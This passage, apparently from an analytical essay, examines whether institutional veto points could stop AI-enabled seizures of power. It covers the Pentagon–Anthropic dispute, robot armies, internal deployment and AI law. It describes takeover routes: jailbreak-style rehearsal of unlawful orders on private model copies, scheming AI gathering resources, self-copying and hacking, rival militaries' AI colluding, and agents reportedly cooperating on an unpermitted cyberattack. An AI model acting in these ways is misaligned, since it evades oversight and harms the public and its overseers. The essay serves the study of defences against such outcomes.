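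By September, the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, said the military had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir is a defence contractor whose software had used Claude, and it has an interest in reassuring its customers, so his claim about operations is weaker evidence than the replacement itself.

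### How much can a supplier's refusal stop?

Surveillance could help a leader find opponents, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to act against those opponents. So although nobody in this dispute accused the president of planning to seize power, the case gives some idea of how a supplier's refusal would fare in a more dangerous situation.

Anthropic had no legal veto, and its practical veto was limited. Its restrictions were contract terms that it could not monitor or technically enforce. It could decline a new agreement, but if the department had broken the old one, Anthropic might never have known. A supplier in this position is most useful as a check before the government depends on its product, much as a legislature is when it decides whether to pay for a weapon.

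A remote off switch would make the supplier's veto far stronger. Anthropic could then disable Claude during a coup, as the railway workers stopped Kornilov's trains. But it could also disable Claude during a war, or threaten to do so to get what it wanted. A company that could cut off an army on its own authority would be a security risk, even if its current executives had excellent judgement. The lack of such a switch helped Anthropic win in California.

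The D.C. Circuit's reasoning creates a similar difficulty for AI that refuses unlawful orders. Developers have to design refusals into a model in advance, and Katsas treated the possibility of hidden refusals as a reason to exclude the supplier. Refusals that the government had agreed to and tested would be easier to defend, but this would require a government that wanted them.

Other suppliers can also weaken a company's refusal. The Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI while distancing itself from Anthropic, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of BBC reporting. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

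*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to explain why voluntary restraint fails. Each organization chooses a level of restraint from 0 to 1. With the paper's invented parameters, an organization does best by choosing 0.25 if its competitors show no restraint. If they show complete restraint, it does best by choosing 0, because the military work they turn down is then most valuable to it. When all of them respond to one another, restraint settles at 0.15. Sahoo and colleagues want universities, funders and other institutions to have binding vetoes over military uses of AI research, so that the most careful ones don't simply lose the work.

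Any one of five bodies can stop a law that needs the consent of all five, but a government that can buy from any of four suppliers is stopped only if all four refuse. If each supplier refuses with probability 0.5, independently of the others, that happens about 6 percent of the time (0.5^4). If they all follow one common rule, the figure can rise to 50 percent. Suppliers are therefore a stronger check when their refusals are linked, unlike checks inside a government, which protect less when they tend to fail together.

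Congress could ban certain uses of AI, whichever company supplies it. Elected legislators would then decide which uses were acceptable, which would answer Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives". The limits would also no longer depend on a company whose commercial interests may change. However, a president could veto such a law, and a secret programme might evade it.

Retaliation may matter even if Anthropic eventually wins. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers raised concerns with it about them. The government replied that Anthropic still spoke freely and had risen in value, but Lin attributed this to her suspension of the measures. Another supplier might drop a restriction to avoid a long court case.

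### AI for legislatures, courts and auditors

Giving legislatures and courts capable AI avoids some of these problems, because they already have the authority to decide whether the executive is acting lawfully. An auditor with access to payment records could use AI to notice on the same day that an agency had stopped paying for something Congress had funded. Congressional staff could examine thousands of contracts before a vote, and a plaintiff's lawyers could prepare a case faster.

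AI would help most where lack of time or staff prevents oversight. It would do less to shorten the delays that appeals, slow compliance and the government's control of information caused in the DOGE cases. An auditor can't analyse records that an agency won't hand over, and better analysis would not give the Government Accountability Office the power to release withheld money.

Madison thought that people in each branch needed both the means and the motive to resist the others, and AI supplies only the means. Better software would not have made Hungary's parliament resist Orbán, since most of its members belonged to his party. It would help an opposition party or an independent court more, as long as the leader couldn't take it away.

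In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), the executive-branch agency that handles purchasing for much of the US government, announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the GSA immediately suspended Claude on its shared AI platform. Lin found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully, and most of them had issued their orders within hours of Trump's. If Congress and the courts relied on an executive agency for AI, a president might be able to cut them off just as quickly. They would be safer with their own contracts, budgets and computers.

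AI systems used as checks would still depend on whoever trained them. For example, a developer might train a model to interpret presidential power slightly too broadly. If government lawyers used that model to defend an order, congressional staff used it to assess the order, and a judge's clerk used it to check the arguments, all three might overlook the same weakness. If an AI reviewer misses an abuse 20 percent of the time, two reviewers with independent errors both miss it only 4 percent of the time, but two copies that make the same errors still miss it 20 percent of the time.

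### Why thousands of copies may count as one veto player

Tsebelis calls a veto player "absorbed" if its preferences match another's, because it then adds no constraint. Copies of one AI model may be absorbed in this way. A government that replaces 1,000 soldiers with 1,000 robots running the same model could therefore be left with one possible refusal instead of 1,000.

Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 30 percent chance of refusing an order, independently of the others, and the order fails if at least 100 refuse. About 300 will refuse, so the order almost certainly fails. Now suppose 1,000 robots run the same model and always react alike. There is a 30 percent chance that they all refuse, and otherwise none do. The average number of refusals is still 300, but the order now succeeds 70 percent of the time.

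Real copies would differ somewhat, because they would receive different information and models choose their words partly at random. Real soldiers are not independent either. But a commander can give every robot the same instructions, and he can test them first on a private copy of the model. If the copy refuses, he can delete the conversation and try different wording, whereas sounding out a colonel risks exposure. If each wording has an independent 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 works is about 92 percent (1 − 0.95^50). He could then send the successful wording to every robot.

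Reporting refusals to someone outside the chain of command would make such rehearsals riskier. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. A legislature could require agencies to send similar records to an independent auditor. The rule would need to protect military secrets, and a plotter with an unrecorded copy of the model could still evade it.

Using several models also helps if a seizure of power needs all of them to cooperate. If three models each had an independent 30 percent chance of refusing, at least one would refuse about 66 percent of the time. But a leader who can choose which models control the weapons will avoid the ones that refuse, so using several models is a safeguard only if someone else fixes the selection beforehand.

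Few companies make suitable models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Government purchases may be split differently, but the Pentagon's replacements for Claude also came from very few companies. Even models from different companies may share weaknesses, because developers use similar training data and methods.

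### Could obedience spread between AI agents?

AI agents that work together may also influence one another, as officers do in a coup. If each agent's behaviour depends partly on what it sees the others do, a plotter might need to persuade only a few copies to obey an unlawful order and let the rest see them comply.

Refusal might spread too if agents could see that others had refused, and perhaps more easily if a court had publicly rejected the order. Developers may also train models so firmly against helping with a violent seizure of power that what other agents do makes little difference.

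The only way to find out how AI agents respond to unlawful orders in groups is to test them in groups. A model that refuses such an order 98 times out of 100 when alone might behave quite differently after seeing other agents obey. An army that tested only single copies would not discover this before deploying them.

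## Do veto points bind a company or an AI system that holds no public office?

Veto points apply to acts of state, such as passing a law, spending public money or calling out troops. A company or an AI system that gained power by other means might never reach one. People outside an AI company also generally have no right to test the models it keeps for its own use, whereas an army that buys AI agents can test them before deploying them.

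*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, argues that concentrated power leads to catastrophe only if the available ways of correcting it fail, so a convincing scenario must explain why they would. For a company or an AI system, that means asking who could stop each step of a seizure.

### Which steps need consent

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) sorts power into five kinds: wealth, control over knowledge, control over the stories people hear, physical force, and the authority people grant to institutions they consider legitimate. Constitutions mostly regulate this last kind. A company can become rich, run the systems people consult for information, and own important infrastructure without anyone voting on it.

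For an American AI company, the main steps look roughly like this:

| Step | Whose consent the law requires | Who could refuse in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Build a large data centre | Usually local planning authorities | Chip makers, electricity companies, lenders |
| Train a more capable model | Generally nobody | Engineers, cloud providers |
| Use the model only inside the company | Generally nobody | Employees with access |
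| Sell it to the armed forces | The buyer, within a budget approved by the legislature | Officers and officials who would have to use it |
| Make heavy weapons | Federal licensing authorities | Suppliers, engineers |
| Use force against the government | Nobody can make this lawful | Soldiers and police |

Training a model and using it internally are the steps that need the least consent, and they could also give a company its biggest advantage. Many laws restrain companies, but most punish certain acts afterwards instead of requiring consent beforehand. In Tsebelis's terms, a company's freedom to train models is part of the status quo, so the company can keep training them unless the veto players agree to change the law.

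*AI Labs Wouldn't be Convicted of Treason or Sedition* examines how a company could lawfully become stronger than its government. The US Constitution limits treason to making war on the country or helping its enemies, and seditious conspiracy requires an agreement to use force. A company that builds a model capable of overthrowing the government, but has no plan to use it that way, has committed neither crime.

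### Cotra's argument about a lead of a few months

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that one company could gain this kind of strength quickly. She notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. A lead of a few months matters little while progress is steady, but it could matter a lot once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

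Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. If research becomes ten times faster for both, the second company is still three months behind, but the gap between them grows to what would have been 30 months of progress at the old pace. If research only doubles in speed, the gap grows to six months of progress.

If research returned to the old pace, the wider gap between the two companies would shrink back to three months' progress within three months. The leader would have to turn its advantage into something more durable before then.

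Cotra describes two ways the company might do this. The first is that it could sell its AI to the government. Police forces and armies will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do or by stopping hostile drones. If one company's AI were far better than any other, the state would depend on it completely, and people might have to rely on a model such as Claude for protection against that same model. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the AI systems throughout the government would in effect be double agents.

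The company could instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Small groups with new weapons have often beaten larger ones. Tom Davidson of Forethought gave 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, the example of the longbow at Agincourt. He thinks the difference now is that a group inside a country might develop such weapons fast enough to overthrow its own government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term "snap coups" for cases where whoever controls a superintelligent system overturns the existing political or military authority.

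A company that sells to the government faces veto points, because officials and legislators decide what to buy. But they are not really free to refuse if only one company's AI can stop the attacks they face. A company that develops weapons in secret avoids nearly all veto points until it starts manufacturing.

The argument depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research, as Cotra says. It also holds only if the leader keeps its lead. A rival might steal the model, hire the leader's staff or catch up because it has more chips. The second route may also be slower than the gap in capability suggests, because turning a weapon design into a weapon requires factories and test sites, which take time to build and are much harder to hide than software.

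### Models used only inside a company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine *internal deployment*, in which a developer makes an AI system available only to itself. They work mainly at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. They argue that companies have growing reasons to keep their best models private, because a model that can do AI research helps its owner pull further ahead, while selling it gives rivals some of the benefit. Some advanced models might therefore never reach customers.

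They found almost no governance of internal deployment in 2025. They also warn that a company could build up economic and political power without anyone outside noticing, which could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. If that happened, legislators and judges wouldn't know there was anything to object to.

Existing law may already cover AI systems that a company uses only internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. It is uncertain whether a court would read the others that way, and many such laws require only reports. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, makes large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't let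 the state refuse permission.

Rules for biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides are stricter than those for AI, and include limits on access and use inside the organizations that handle them. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up similar controls, with a board to supervise internal deployment, limits on which staff can use the most advanced systems, and reports to selected government agencies. They suggest governments could offer energy supplies and better security in return. An internal board would add a veto player, although the company would presumably choose its members.

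Cotra proposes two legal requirements. A company would have to sell any model it uses internally, so that nobody has exclusive access. It would also have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them to do something else. An outside body would need to check compliance with both rules.

Under the first rule, a company that considered a model too dangerous to sell would also have to stop using it, even for safety research. That might be a useful restraint, but it might also push the company to sell the model. Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level, but she sees a conflict with preventing an AI takeover, because a close race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe.

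### Would the government step in?

The post *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* takes the opposing view, arguing that governments have a monopoly on force and would surely notice what was happening before AI changed the physical balance of power. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) means AI that far surpasses them.

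*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives some support to this view. It argues that a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to keep secret, and that states that recognized the danger early could interfere before it succeeded. If AI improved military power only gradually, other states could keep up. The paper is about rival states, but a company's data centres are even easier for its own government to reach. Police can enter the buildings, officials can order the electricity company to cut the power, and the company has no troops to stop them.

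The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government's executive branch can act against a company within days. However, President Trump's order affected Anthropic's sales, not its ability to train models, and a court soon suspended the order.

The state's advantage in force may help explain why nonplus, writing in Forethought's newsletter, assigned only about 8 percent to routes that involve just a company's leader. Forethought argues in its policy paper that AI could free both company leaders and heads of state from needing many helpers, but that government is a special problem because of its size and its monopoly on the legitimate use of violence.

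These arguments assume that the government notices in time, wants to act and still can. None of this is certain.

The government may not notice the most important changes, because they happen inside a company. According to Forethought, a 2026 executive order gives at least some parts of the US government access to advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That helps with models a company plans to release, but perhaps not with one it intends to keep to itself. In tabletop exercises run by the makers of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, players representing governments have sometimes reacted so little that the leading company ended up with the power. These exercises show what informed people find plausible, but they are poor evidence of how often such an outcome would occur.

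A government may also prefer to work with the company. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral joined the G7 leaders at their June 2026 meeting, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Such a meeting is not sinister, but a president who wants a company's help to stay in office does not want to restrain it. Tsebelis would call that president an absorbed veto player.

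Finally, the government may depend on the company too much to act against it. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that a state is not fully sovereign if it can't defend its computer systems without privileged access to a company's model. It also predicts that plotters will pressure or infiltrate whichever organization controls access to the best AI, which would make the company a node of the kind Luttwak described. Officials can safely cut off a data centre while its AI is only a commercial product, but doing so could leave the country defenceless once that AI protects the electricity grid and the armed forces.

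The government's practical veto over a company is therefore strongest early, when the danger is hardest to see. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* concludes that nobody knows whether governments will take control in time, or whether it would be good if they did. Government control could stop dangerous AI from spreading, but it could also concentrate power in officials' hands. One reader of Cotra's post thought her scenario less likely than one in which the executive branch takes over much of the decision about what advanced AI is trained to do. The danger would then be a president with too much power, and the ordinary constitutional checks would apply again.

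### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A company's board is the closest thing it has to a legislature. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) compares the boards and senior executives that company leaders depend on to the ruling coalitions that heads of state need. OpenAI's board had unusually strong legal powers. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

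On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said that he had not been consistently candid with them but gave few details. Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. One of the four directors who had removed Altman also signed it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of those four directors left the board.

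A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. The employees, however, had a practical veto because the company was worth little without them, and they used it to protect Altman. They faced a coordination problem like that of officers in a coup. An employee who resigned alone would have risked a career for nothing, but each could see from a public list of hundreds of signatures that the others would leave too. Microsoft's offer made leaving less risky. Many employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was about to let them sell shares.

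AI could shift this balance toward either the board or the chief executive. If AI did most of OpenAI's research, a threat by 700 employees to resign would worry the board much less. But a chief executive with loyal AI might not need the employees either, and Stead and Hobbs warn that such a person might not need the senior executives or the board. The outcome might then depend on who controlled access to the computers when the board voted.

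### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more success with a slower process. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Because the nonprofit was a charity incorporated in Delaware and operating in California, both attorneys general could go to court to protect its assets and purpose. After discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

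The two offices agreed not to oppose a revised plan in October 2025, subject to several conditions:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new company and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards, including a halt to the release of a model.
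- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The safety committee has something close to a legal veto, since it can stop a release before it happens, but this doesn't necessarily stop the company from using the model internally. The committee's independence also matters. At first, nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the nonprofit had little reason to overrule it. The conditions require at least two nonprofit directors who do not sit on the company's board, but this requirement had a year to take effect.

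This check took about ten months, from the plan's announcement to the final agreement. It worked because OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to sue over a particular transaction. They had no similar opportunity to intervene when OpenAI trained a model, and would have had much less influence over a rival that no charity controlled.

### California and federal action in 2026

California took more direct action after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). If a court agreed, it could order OpenAI to change how the company works. That order could come quickly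 if a judge were willing to act before trial, as judges did in the DOGE cases, but the state did not sue until four months after the attack.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began an inquiry in the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

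A subpoena can force a company to reveal what it is doing, though it cannot stop the company from training a model. Disclosure could matter more than a penalty, because secrecy makes internal deployment hard to check. The FTC can also ask a court to stop a practice that breaks consumer protection law, but that law is much better suited to a company that misleads its customers than to one that has no customers for its most powerful model.

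| Check | What it could block | How quickly it acted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | The chief executive's continued leadership | At once, but reversed within five days |
| California and Delaware attorneys general | OpenAI's change of structure | About ten months from plan to agreement |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The release of a model | Can act before a release |
| California's lawsuit | Practices that a court finds unlawful | Filed four months after the attack |
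| FTC inquiry | Unfair or deceptive practices | Demanding evidence and testimony several months after it began |

If Cotra is right that a three-month lead could become decisive, only the board and the safety committee can clearly act fast enough, and both are part of OpenAI, the organization they are meant to check. The outside bodies are more independent, but they mostly act after something has gone wrong.

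They also differ in their independence from the president. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, so a company allied with him might have little to fear from the commission. California's attorney general answers to the state's voters, so he would remain a check if the White House and an AI company worked together, much as opposition mayors remained a check in Poland.

### How an AI takeover could pass through institutions

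An AI system holds no public office and can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, so many paths to an AI takeover would require people to act for it or give it authority.

An AI system that advised ministers could persuade them to make decisions that served its own ends, without breaking any rule. Every veto player would still have its vote, but a legislature advised by the same model might see no reason to object.

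Another is *delegated authority*, in which governments or companies let AI run things for them. Cotra considers what might happen if the US and Chinese militaries both relied on AI systems with secret goals of their own. The two systems might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. Each government would have lawfully approved its own system, partly to defend itself against the other. Rival AI systems, like rival armed forces, are a poor safeguard if they have more in common with each other than with the people they serve.

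An AI system could also gain resources by buying them. If a company let AI manage its computing budget, the AI might buy more computing power than the company's work required. Spending limits, a second human signature and checks by banks and suppliers would all be veto points, though constitutions don't mention them.

Legal vetoes have value on all these paths because somebody can say no, but people may not know what they are agreeing to. Stix and colleagues worry about systems that *scheme*, meaning they secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. A company might use such a system to automate AI research, or even to replace its safety researchers, and give it more access each time it did well. The system could gather resources for months with the company's consent.

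Granting less authority, and making it easier to take back, would reduce this risk. If an army lets AI plan supplies for a year before deciding whether to let it choose targets, the second decision is another chance to refuse. Refusal becomes harder once the army has dismissed the people who used to do the planning.

### How an AI takeover could bypass institutions

An AI system that copied itself to outside computers, or took control of infrastructure by hacking, would not need anyone's consent. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that AI agents had worked together on a cyberattack without permission, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Taking power from a government would require much more than a cyberattack, but legal vetoes would be equally irrelevant.

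Practical vetoes would still matter. AI systems run on chips that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people provide nearly all of these. A system that depended on human technicians could not safely turn against them, because they could switch off its computers if they knew which ones it was using and enough of them acted together. Robots that could run power stations and repair data centres would remove the technicians' veto, just as robot soldiers would remove the army's.

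The steps that most need watching depend on how an AI system takes power. If it works through institutions, people can refuse it authority, money or access to weapons. If it bypasses institutions, the best chance to refuse comes earlier, when a company decides whether to train the system and what to connect it to. In most places the law leaves those decisions to the company.

### Does it help to spread computing among many owners?

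Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

A company that tried to seize power using rented computers would need its suppliers to keep them running, so each large supplier would have a practical veto. Google has its own data centres and designs many of its own chips, so it is less exposed. TSMC could slow almost anyone's expansion by refusing to make more chips, but that would not switch off the chips a company already had.

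If an AI system is hostile, the effect of dispersing computing among operators depends on how much the system needs. In an invented example, ten operators each hold a tenth of the available computing, and the system has a 20 percent chance of breaking into any one of them. In the alternative, a single operator holds all the computing, and the system has the same 20 percent chance of breaking in.

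| What the AI system needs | One operator | Ten operators with independent weaknesses | Ten operators with the same weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to any one operator | 20% | 89% | 20% |
| Control of at least six-tenths of the computing | 20% | 0.6% | 20% |

Dividing computing evenly among ten operators is an excellent defence if an AI system needs most of it, because the system has to breach six operators separately. If the system needs to breach only one, and has an independent 20% chance with each, its chance of success is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). If all ten run the same vulnerable software, one flaw exposes them all, and dividing the computing gives no protection.

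A large company can afford better defences than a small one, so moving computing from Google to dozens of small firms might mostly create easier targets. A system that broke into one operator could also use that operator's computers to look for weaknesses in the others, and the 0.6 percent would then be too low. Dispersal slows such a system only if operators can detect an intrusion and cut their connections before it spreads.

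The same applies to electricity, water and communications. Shutting down a whole country is harder if many separate companies run the networks, but an attacker who only wants to cause enough damage to threaten a government can look for the weakest network.

An AI system is also harder to remove when its copies are spread across many operators. If ten operators are running copies, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of finding and deleting its own, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 percent (0.9^10), compared with 90 percent if only one operator had copies.

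## Do veto points also slow the defence against a shift of power?

Most defences against an AI-enabled seizure of power, such as limits on military robots or inspections of AI companies, would need new laws. A new law needs the consent of every veto player, just as a president's request for extra powers does. Veto points therefore help to preserve existing law, but power can shift without any change in the law.

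### Policy drift

By the early 2000s, most researchers thought welfare states had largely resisted attempts to cut them, and the United States looked like a clear case. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, agreed that most American programmes had survived, but found that they protected people less and less well because they had not adapted as the risks people faced changed. For example, fewer employers provided health insurance, and Congress did not fill the gap. Hacker called this kind of change *drift*.

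The federal minimum wage, for example, last rose in 2009, to $7.25 an hour. By 2024 inflation had cut its purchasing power by about 30 percent, without any vote in Congress.

Drift can also be a strategy. *Layering and Drift* (Farrell, 2005), a commentary on Hacker's work, explains that American veto points make it extremely difficult to abolish a large programme. Opponents of a programme can instead block every attempt to update it and wait, and they need to control only one veto point to do this.

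Hacker expected drift where the political system obstructs new laws and a programme's own rules give officials little room to adapt it. Giving officials more discretion would therefore reduce drift. This remedy is awkward for AI because the same discretion would help a president who wanted to stretch old powers to new uses.

In the earlier numerical example, drift can give the executive power that the vetoes would have blocked if it had asked openly. The executive has power of 30 and wants 90, the legislature wants 50 and the court wants 35. If the executive asks for more power, it can get at most 40. Now suppose that nobody changes the law, but AI makes it so much easier to search records and enforce rules that the executive's real power rises to 60, which is 20 more than it could have got by asking. The legislature and the court would both like to reduce it, but the executive can veto any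 reduction.

If power had drifted only to 45, the legislature and the court would disagree about which way to move it. No change can pass while power sits between the lowest and highest of the three preferences, here 35 and 90.

### When a state needs fewer people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger shift, in which most people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone planning it. They say citizens keep a state working for them in two ways, through formal procedures such as elections and through the state's need for its citizens. They suspect that this need matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state that doesn't need its citizens.

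States need people in several ways, and AI could reduce each of them:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and productive. If AI does most of the work, the government can live on the profits from AI.
- **Force.** A government cannot treat the families of its soldiers and police too badly, or they may turn on it. Automated forces would remove this restraint.
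- **Administration and law.** Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply rules. AI could take over much of this work and also write laws too complex for most people to follow.

Governments would have ordinary reasons to make these changes. AI administration may be cheaper and faster, and a country that insists on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue while ministers increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

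A veto player may never see a reason to object during this process. A tax office buys software, an army replaces some drivers, and a court uses AI to draft routine rulings. Each step may be lawful and sensible. By the time the combined effect is obvious, reversing it would need legislation, and the people who gained from it could use the veto points to block that legislation.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The evidence on oil is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did hinder democracy after about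 1980, once governments had taken the revenue from foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police and ministries, so the comparison may understate what AI could do.

Another objection is that the vote alone may be enough to keep governments answering to their citizens. Pensioners mostly don't work or serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. Veto points would help protect the vote, since taking it away means changing the law, often the constitution. I think this is the best reason to doubt that established democracies would quickly stop answering to their citizens. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how well voting rights would last if the whole population were in the pensioners' position.

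Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to correct another would move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for example, citizens would depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them. They also point out that influence between parts of society can be harmful, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape policy and culture.

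AI systems that faithfully served their users might warn them about the shift of power. But a user who understands the danger and refuses to use AI may still fall behind competitors who rely on it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can act together, and many veto points make that harder at the national level.

The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, and nobody has yet measured such a loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking it through measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue more heavily, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

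### American AI law

The United States has argued for two years over who may regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, but Republican leaders used a procedure that requires only a simple majority. The Senate still removed the ban on July 1, by 99 votes to 1.

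Supporters of the ban tried again that November. Congressional leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they could not get enough support, and the bill passed without it.

In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband grants and other money from states with such laws. Six months later, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld funds under the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

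A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Congress can override state laws (*pre-emption*), but a federal agency can do so only with powers Congress has given it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has used this argument to contest every federal attempt at pre-emption since that December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) profiles its campaign.

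In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise in a draft House bill. It would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, large developers would have to publish how they handle risks, including whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Some Democrats and safety campaigners disliked the override, and one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

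By September, industry leaders' warnings had made the subject urgent, but no bill had enough support to pass. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) lists several stalled bills, including one to set up a federal testing programme and another to require a "kill switch" in powerful models. Trump called the danger a "hoax". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies could regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately (NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026)). The only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

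By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI. It had passed narrower AI laws, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes websites remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones.

States did more. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require large developers to have plans to prevent catastrophes. In 2026 the Illinois legislature almost unanimously approved a similar bill that also requires independent audits. ABC News found that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, so Trump's order does not seem to have discouraged them.

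The same kinds of veto point both blocked protection and preserved it:

| Proposal | Where it stopped | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter California safety law, 2024 | The governor's veto | Blocked |
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | The Senate | Preserved |
| Ban attached to the defence bill, late 2025 | Too little support in Congress | Preserved |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill, 2026 | Stalled in Congress | National rules blocked, state rules preserved |
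| Federal testing and kill-switch bills, 2026 | Stalled in Congress | Blocked |

The effect depends on existing law. Deadlock in Congress protected the rules that California had passed, but it protected nothing in states without such rules, although people there may benefit if a company follows California's rules everywhere.

The laws the states preserved are also limited. They mostly require developers to plan for accidents and attacks, and to report on them. A state cannot decide what AI the Pentagon buys or whom military robots obey. Congress would have to act on the questions most closely tied to a seizure of power, and if it deadlocks, the president keeps the freedom he already has.

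### How the delays compare with AI progress

A legislature's slowness matters more if the technology it regulates is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside estimate so far of whether AI progress is accelerating. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on the company's models, computing and use of AI.

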